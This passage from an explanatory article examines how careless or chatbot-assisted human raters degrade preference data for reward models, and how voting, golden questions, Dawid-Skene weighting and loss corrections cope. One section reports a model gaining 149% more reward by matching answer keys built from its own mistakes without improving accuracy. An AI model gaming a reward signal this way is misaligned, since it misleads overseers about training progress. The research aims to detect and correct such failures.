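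Afzali and colleagues injected far more bias, adding labels that favored the longer response at rates of 30% and 50%. They trained a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the starting model. The trained model won only 36% of the time at the lower rate and 35% at the higher one. Its answers were slightly longer at the higher rate, but with 150 test prompts the difference could be chance. They report no result for the same data without the added labels, so it isn't clear how much of the poor performance the bias caused.

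### When majority votes don't help

A developer can also pay several people to rate each pair and keep the majority's choice. This works well when raters make mistakes independently. If three such raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five raters, it is right 83.7% of the time.

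If all three raters make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the developer has paid three times as much for the same answer. If just two raters paste the pair into the same chatbot and submit its choice, they outvote the third whenever that rater disagrees, so the majority is exactly as accurate as the chatbot, however carefully the third rater reads.

Shared mistakes also make raters look reliable. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree with each other on 58% of pairs, while two people who submit the same chatbot's choice agree on all of them. A developer who judged quality by agreement would prefer the two who used the chatbot.

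Majority voting can fail even when raters don't use a common tool. In the example with 20% length-followers, each randomly chosen rater has a 48% chance of picking the shorter response that careful readers prefer. A majority of three picks it 47% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 34%. If those 20% flipped coins instead, each rater would have a 58% chance of picking it, and a majority of three would pick it 62% of the time.

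### Experiments with random errors

Several studies have deliberately corrupted labels to test how well training withstands errors. Swapping the winner and loser does more damage than replacing a vote with a coin flip, because a coin flip still gives the original answer half the time. Swapping 30% of labels at random in such a study therefore has the same average effect as having 60% of raters flip coins.

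Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, made swaps of this kind in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy changed little until they had swapped 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% swapped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and at least 90% in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Those percentages make the models look somewhat more robust than they were, because a model can get half the comparisons right by guessing. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would score 50%, which is 71% of that best. A model that kept 95% of its accuracy would score 66.5% and retain most of what it had learned. One that kept 79% would score about 55%, which isn't much better than guessing.

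The reward models also became less confident. As Shen and colleagues swapped more labels, the predicted probability that the better response would win moved toward 50%. The coin-flip formula predicts this shrinking lead. Accuracy doesn't change until a model ranks the worse response higher, since a 51% prediction counts the same as a 99% one. The smaller lead can still matter in later training, where smaller score gaps provide a weaker training signal.

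Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of wrong labels on the final model in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, so they knew exactly which labels were wrong. They trained a smaller model to write summaries and hold conversations, then used the large reward model to compare the smaller model's responses before and after this training.

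When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This is partly because swapping a share s of labels multiplies the average lead by 1 − 2s, so the first 10 points of errors remove a fifth of the lead, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat its earlier version more than half the time.

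Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error. One reversed labels at random, one made errors more likely when two responses were close in quality, and one added random amounts to the scores before comparing them. All three did similar damage at the same error rate, and they suggest that the rate of errors matters more than the type. That conclusion is too broad. None of the three favored a feature such as length, so the comparison shows only that different kinds of random error have similar effects.

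### Random ratings on a seven-point scale

Some developers ask raters how much better one response is than another. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a human-rated dataset with a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They corrupted the labels in two ways. One replaced a label with any of the seven options at random, and the other moved it one step up or down with equal probability. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where guessing scores about 0.5.

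| Share of labels corrupted | Random replacement | One step up or down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

Replacing labels at random is close to what a rater who clicks without reading would do, and accuracy fell gradually as more labels were replaced. The model still learned something useful when three-quarters of the labels were random. The small differences in the table may not mean much, since the model scored higher with every label shifted than with none shifted.

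The second kind of corruption moves each label in a random direction. Afsharrad and colleagues call it "systematic" and say it represents raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, but a rater who consistently overstates them would move every label away from zero. The procedure also can't reverse a preference. A label of +1 becomes either 0 or +2, and only ties can end up favoring the wrong response. The stable scores therefore show that a reward model can tolerate small random errors in the strength of a preference, but they don't show that it can tolerate raters who all err in the same direction.

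### Wrong answers in the answer key

Bad labels can also affect training on problems with checkable answers, where a program rewards the model for matching an answer key. Earlier studies reported that models learned almost as much from wrong answers as from right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that this research was flawed because at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one widely used dataset were correct.

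After removing the correct answers, researchers trained a mathematics model on 12,769 problems whose answer keys were all wrong. Its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than that of a model trained on correct answers, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. When the researchers varied the share of wrong answers, the loss in accuracy grew from 1.5% when 10% were wrong to 9.8% when all were wrong.

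The researchers generated the wrong answers with the same model they later trained. The model could therefore match the answer key by repeating its own mistakes, and its average reward was 149% higher than on the correct data. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

Random answers did even more damage. When the researchers used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the answer to each problem, the model ended up 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. This is consistent with the finding that reward models withstand random votes. A random vote between two responses is right half the time, while a random number in that range has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the correct answer.

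Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had actually made. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for training models to turn ordinary questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 (62%). Training on the original examples instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models. Real human mistakes can therefore lower accuracy even when a program assigns the reward. But these were errors in written queries, often caused by ambiguous questions, so the results don't measure how much harm a rater does by clicking without reading.

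### The missing test with careless people

None of the preference experiments used votes from people known to be careless, and apparently no published study has. The results for random errors suggest that a reward model can tolerate a fairly large share of raters who choose at random, but they don't show whether it can tolerate real careless raters, who may favor longer answers, familiar formatting or whichever answer a chatbot picks.

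Researchers could test the effect of careless ratings directly by asking one group of raters to finish as quickly as possible, as Goldammer and colleagues did with conscripts, and paying another group to read the same pairs carefully. They could then train a reward model on each group's votes and test both models on new votes from careful readers. Testing on ordinary votes could favor the model that had learned the careless group's habits.

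Until someone runs such a test, any estimate depends on a guess about what careless raters do. Suppose 10% of raters are careless, and a quarter of those pick the longer response while the rest choose at random. The shorter response then needs the support of only 51.4% of careful raters to win, so very few individual rankings would change. But when two responses are equally good, the longer one would win 51.25% of the votes. With a penalty of 0.1, as before, training on those votes could produce a model that writes the longer answer 62% of the time.

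## How ratings can be protected, filtered and corrected

Developers can act without knowing exactly how careless raters behave. They can choose and pay raters differently, check the work, weight the votes or adjust the training. Acting early is safer than repairing bad votes afterwards, which requires guessing what went wrong with them.

### Choosing and paying raters

A single study gives a researcher little evidence about any one worker, but a platform may see the same worker in hundreds of studies. Suppose a check catches half of careless workers and wrongly flags 5% of careful ones. If a platform ran the check in ten studies and banned anyone flagged at least three times, it would remove about 95% of workers who are careless every time and only about 1% of those who are always careful.

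The same rule works badly if workers are careless only some of the time. If everyone is careless in one study out of ten, the rule bans about 6% of workers, who are no worse than the rest. A careful person with dyslexia or weak English may also fail the same check repeatedly, and then lose access to the platform instead of just one payment.

There is decent evidence that vetting helps. Douglas and colleagues got far better data from Mechanical Turk workers on CloudResearch's approved list than from those they recruited without it. Platforms' claims about their own detectors deserve more caution. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* advertises identity checks, more than 110 pre-screening checks and a bot detector with "100% accuracy in testing". The company promises a double refund for submissions by AI agents, but only if its own detector flags them, and it won't accept a researcher's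 own evidence. The offer also excludes people who paste in answers from a chatbot. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, nobody has independently validated platforms' countermeasures against people who are trying to beat them.

Higher pay may not make raters more careful. Suppose a comparison pays $0.60 and takes two and a half minutes to read properly. A careful rater earns $14.40 an hour, and one who clicks after ten seconds earns $216. Doubling the rate doubles both figures, so careful work becomes more worthwhile, but so does rushing. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, though a rater can then leave the task open and do something else.

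Fair pay may still attract people who want to do the job well, and there are good reasons for it besides data quality. But much of the support for it as a remedy for chatbot use is opinion. Of the 155 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 127 gave usable answers to an open question about chatbot-written data, and only two of those 127 suggested that fair pay, meaningful tasks or realistic time limits reduce chatbot use. Many data workers say their time limits are too short, so developers can at least time a few careful readers before setting one.

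### What researchers do about chatbot answers

Of the 155 researchers, 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those had noticed chatbot use. Nearly all of the 44 had expected it, and 31 had taken precautions. The most common were warnings (21 researchers) and attention checks (19). Ten had blocked copying and pasting, and six had used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to stop bots. Attention checks are poorly suited to this purpose, because current chatbots pass most of them.

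When they found suspect answers, 25 of the 44 excluded them and six kept them without special treatment. In addition, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. The signs they relied on most were writing that seemed like AI and unusually fast completion, so some of them have probably refused to pay people who simply write formally or work quickly.

Velutharambath and colleagues recruited volunteers, so researchers who worry about chatbots may be overrepresented. The survey also covers written answers, and none of the writing-style signs would help detect chatbot use when a worker only selects an option such as "B".

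Combining several defenses seems to work better than relying on one, but some suspect answers still get through. After 45% of participants in their pilot study copied or pasted something, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) blocked pasting in the main study, where 4.7% of participants still tried to copy or paste (*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*). They also hid an instruction in white text, which 16 participants followed. Only two of them had a low score on Google's bot detector. A few other participants passed every check but submitted identical nonsense.

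### Hidden questions with known answers

Careless work is easy to spot when there is an answer key, such as when a worker labels a photo of a cat as a dog. Most preference comparisons have no key, because two people can read both responses carefully and still disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this weakens the usual form of quality control, in which an expert rates a sample of the same comparisons and counts how often the rater agrees.

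If careful people, including experts, prefer response A 60% of the time, a rater who reads everything agrees with an expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time, so telling the two apart reliably would take several thousand comparisons. If careful people prefer A 95% of the time, the attentive rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are usually enough.

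Liu and colleagues estimated how much people disagree in four public datasets. For three of them, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 comparisons to assess one rater, who might complete 1,000 in a week. They point out that a company that could afford that much checking could pay experts to do the rating instead.

A cheaper option is to hide some comparisons with obvious answers among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that these "golden questions" should have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the task. An instruction such as "Please select the first option" has a certain answer but is easy to recognize as a check.

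To find golden questions, the researchers ran a reward model on existing comparisons and kept those it was most certain about. Within the most certain tenth, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of six public datasets. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, failing a golden question predicted poor performance on the remaining comparisons better than failing to follow an explicit instruction did.

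That result partly follows from how they measured quality. They counted disagreement with the dataset's existing labels as "doing badly", so a careful person with unusual preferences could fail on both counts.

Using a reward model to pick the questions can also let careless raters pass. A reward model that has learned to favor length will tend to be most certain when the longer response is also the better one, so a rater who always picks the longer response will pass those questions. Developers should include some questions in which the shorter or plainer response is clearly better. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the final list, and recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions. Workers who share information can learn to recognize a smaller set.

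### Repeated comparisons and bonuses

Developers can also show a rater the same comparison twice. In the model that Liu and colleagues use in *How Humans Help LLMs*, the two answers match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of comparisons the person reads, and δ is the chance that a careful reader's second answer is no better than a fresh guess. If δ is 0.1, someone who reads everything gives matching answers 95% of the time, someone who reads 80% of the comparisons does so 86% of the time, and a coin flipper does so 50% of the time. These figures don't depend on whether anyone else shares the rater's preferences, so on divisive material this test needs far fewer comparisons than an expert check.

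The test depends on careful people being consistent, and the contradictions that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggest that they often aren't when they have no strong preference. A bigger problem is that the model assumes all careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer response gives matching answers every time and looks better than a careful reader. Swapping the two sides on the second showing exposes people who always click on the left, but not people who always pick the longer response.

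Liu and colleagues also worked out how a company should pay for quality it can't observe directly. The company could pay a fixed bonus to raters who pass a test, or raise pay steadily with the share of checked comparisons they pass. With a bonus, a rater who is confident of passing gains nothing from extra care. As the company checks more comparisons, the test result becomes more predictable, so the rater can safely aim closer to the threshold.

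When a company checks n comparisons, its loss from imperfect monitoring provably shrinks in proportion to 1/n under steadily rising pay and to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss to about a quarter under steadily rising pay and to 44% under a bonus. These are mathematical results about raters who dislike financial risk, and nobody has shown that real raters respond this way.

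Either scheme could backfire if the company pays for consistency alone. Under steadily rising pay, a rater who always picks the longer response would earn more than a careful one. It would be safer to tie pay to golden questions on which the common shortcuts give the wrong answer.

### Weighting raters with the Dawid-Skene method

When several people rate the same item, a developer can count the better raters' votes more heavily. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which presents a set of video clips rated for boredom, confusion and similar states, lays out the procedure in steps much like these:

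1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error rate.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the simplest version, each rater has a single accuracy, a, and each vote gets the weight ln(a/(1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0. If the first votes for A and the other two vote for B, A wins by 2.20 to 0.41, whereas a majority vote would have chosen B. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, A has an 86% chance of being correct.

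Those three people's votes alone could not show how accurate each of them was. The third rater is flipping a coin, so that rater agrees with everyone half the time. This leaves only the agreement between the other two, which can't show which of them is better. The method needs at least three raters who beat chance.

Suppose their accuracies are instead 90%, 70% and 60%. The first two raters agree on 66% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the last two on 54%. The first rater agrees more with each of the others than they do with each other, which suggests that the first is the most accurate. The first estimates of their accuracies, based on majority votes, are 85%, 81% and 73%. With these estimates, the two weaker raters together can still outvote the best one, but by the sixth round they no longer can. With enough items and rounds, the estimates settle at the true values, and the final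 labels are 90% accurate, compared with 83% for majority voting.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when raters differ in the kinds of errors they make. The full version estimates a separate error rate for each true label, so it can give less weight to a rater who nearly always clicks the option on the left.

### When raters share a mistake

Dawid-Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. Suppose five people rate each pair of responses, and the longer response is better in half the pairs. Two raters read carefully and are right 80% of the time, while the other three always pick the longer response.

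The three form a majority on every pair, so the first guess is always the longer response. Step 2 then gives each of them an accuracy of 100%, although they never read the responses. The careful raters agree with those guesses only half the time, so they get an accuracy of 50% and a weight of zero. Further rounds change nothing, and half the final labels are wrong.

The same thing happens if the three paste every pair into one chatbot. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, they again get a perfect score, and the careful raters, who are more accurate than the chatbot, get 62%.

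If developers suspect that some raters take the shortcut of always picking the longer response, they can record votes as "longer" and "shorter" instead of A and B. Those raters then give the same answer every time, and the full version of the method can discount their votes. This works only if enough of the other raters are reading the responses, and it can't help with a shortcut nobody has thought of.

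Asking for more reviews doesn't solve the problem either, because reviewers may share a bias. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being correct, and reviewers approve correct labels 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, two approvals raise the chance that the label is correct to 98%, and five raise it to 99.98%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the reviewers share a bias that makes them approve this label 90% of the time even if it is wrong. Two approvals then raise the chance to only 82%, and further approvals barely change it.

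Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods assuming reviewers err independently can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists. Their own method jointly tracks whether the label is correct and whether reviewers share a bias, and it can request a new label or send the case to an arbitrator instead of requesting another review. When shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this method lowered the expected combined cost of errors and checking by 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the guarantees hold only if the developer knows how often reviewers err and how strong the bias is.

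Shared errors are also a problem for developers who replace human raters with AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

Choosing better judges doesn't remove the overlap in their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Mixing frontier models with weaker open ones gave more independent evidence, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less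 accurate on these comparisons than that of the three frontier models alone.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to find the errors that judges share. The same approach would work for people. Five people using the same shortcut can agree with each other as much as five careful readers do, but a few dozen comparisons with trusted answers are often enough to tell the two groups apart.

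### Correcting the training

A developer who has doubtful ratings can change how the reward model learns from them. In ordinary training, the penalty keeps growing the further a rating is from the model's prediction. A robust loss limits that penalty, so a few mistaken ratings can't pull the model too far. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of votes were random, which has this effect.

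Robust losses, which reduce the influence of surprising votes, work well against occasional misclicks. They can do harm when many raters share a shortcut, because the surprising votes may then come from the careful raters.

Another approach estimates how often raters get each kind of response wrong and corrects for it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for ratings of single responses as good or bad. Let μ be the chance that a rater calls a good response bad, and ν the chance that a rater calls a bad response good. When the recorded rating is "good", the corrected penalty is

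[(1 − ν) × penalty if good − μ × penalty if bad] / (1 − μ − ν)

The formula for a "bad" rating swaps the two penalties and the two error rates.

Suppose a reward model gives a response an 80% chance of being good. The ordinary penalty is 0.223 if the response is good and 1.609 if it is bad. If raters call 10% of good responses bad (μ = 0.1) and 20% of bad responses good (ν = 0.2), the corrected penalties are 0.025 for a "good" rating and 2.005 for a "bad" one. For a response that really is good, the average corrected penalty is 0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 2.005, or 0.223, the same as with perfect ratings.

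The correction works only if the error rates are right, and they generally can't be estimated from noisy ratings alone. Pan and colleagues therefore use a small set of clean ratings as well. They train a second model to estimate the error rates, μ and ν, for each response, then use these estimates to correct the noisy ratings. They measure how far the corrected ratings are from clean ratings of similar responses, and adjust the estimates to reduce that distance. The distance measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

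To test the method, they took three public datasets, kept 5% of the training ratings clean and randomly flipped some of the rest, with a higher chance of flipping for some responses than others. The table shows R² on clean test ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
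| ε-softmax, a robust loss | 0.244 | 0.435 | 0.729 |
| TrainRef, the strongest rival that also uses clean ratings | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the best R² on all three datasets, although several other methods had a smaller average absolute error. Estimating a separate error rate for each response was essential, because R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100 with one rate for the whole dataset. When the reward models were used to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, it scored 0.665 on a standard safety test without correction, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

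CleanRM lets error rates differ between responses, so it could in principle learn that raters are too generous to long answers. Nobody has tested this with real careless raters, and the experiment's artificial errors were separate random flips. The method also assumes that every response is truly either good or bad, and that raters are right more often than wrong in the sense that μ and ν add up to less than 1. Pan and colleagues have not yet extended it to preference comparisons, the usual data for reward models.

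If the people who supply the clean ratings also favor longer responses, the correction will preserve that bias. In a dataset of 100,000 ratings, a clean 5% is 5,000 ratings, which would take more than 200 hours at two and a half minutes each. A large developer can afford that, and it is probably a better use of money than another 100,000 hasty ratings.

### What filtering costs

Removing suspect raters is simpler than correcting their votes, but it can remove the wrong people. Suppose 100 people each rate 50 pairs on a divisive subject. Seventy share the majority view, 20 read carefully but pick the majority's answer only 30% of the time, and ten click at random. A developer who removes everyone who agrees with the majority on less than 40% of pairs would remove about 18 of the 20 minority raters but, on average, fewer than one of the random clickers. The minority's share of the remaining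 raters would be about 2%, down from 20%.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that, on subjective tasks, spam filters that look for erratic answers tended to remove sincere people with unusual opinions, because spammers were often less random than other raters. With most of the methods tested, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. The filters worked best when they removed very few people.

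Models like Dawid-Skene can also mistake a minority's real disagreement for error, giving those raters low weights without removing them. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that allows different groups to have different true answers. In simulations, the method recovered the right labels for a minority that had a quarter as much data as the majority. It has trouble telling real disagreement from spam when an item has too few minority raters.

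Filtering can also change who is represented, because some groups fail checks more often. Harris voters, for example, were overrepresented in Pew's 2024 survey after screening. Rilla and colleagues add that honest participants who keep running into confusing checks may lose trust in the research and put in less effort, which would make the data worse.

Exclusion rules also give researchers room to choose their results, because different tests can flag very different shares of the same sample. A researcher who tries five rules and reports one that gives a significant result has up to a 23% chance of finding a false effect at the usual 5% threshold. The chance is lower because the rules overlap, but still above 5%. Filtering can also matter a great deal for AI data. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that it reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts.

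Researchers can preregister their exclusion rules, which means publishing them before seeing the data, so that they can't pick a rule for the result it gives. A preregistered rule can still be a bad one, and it may miss a form of cheating that appears only during the study. Velutharambath and colleagues also advise researchers to compare their results before and after filtering. If the conclusion is the same both ways, the choice of filter matters little. AI developers could make a similar comparison by training one reward model on all the votes and another on the filtered votes, then testing both on new votes from people paid to read carefully.

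Developers can also give suspect votes less weight instead of removing them. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, the shorter response got 48% of the votes because 200 people always picked the longer one. Counting each of those 200 as half a vote raises the shorter response's share to 53%, while removing them raises it to 60%, the share among careful readers. Weighting corrects less of the error when the developer's suspicion is right, but it lets a sincere rater who is wrongly suspected keep half a vote.

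Weights can also restore the balance between groups after filtering. If a filter removes 30% of older raters and 10% of younger ones, a developer can multiply the remaining older raters' votes by 1/0.7 and the younger ones' by 1/0.9. This restores each group's original share, but it assumes that the remaining raters in each group have the same preferences as those removed. If the filter removed older raters because they held an unusual view, the extra weight goes to older raters who don't hold it.
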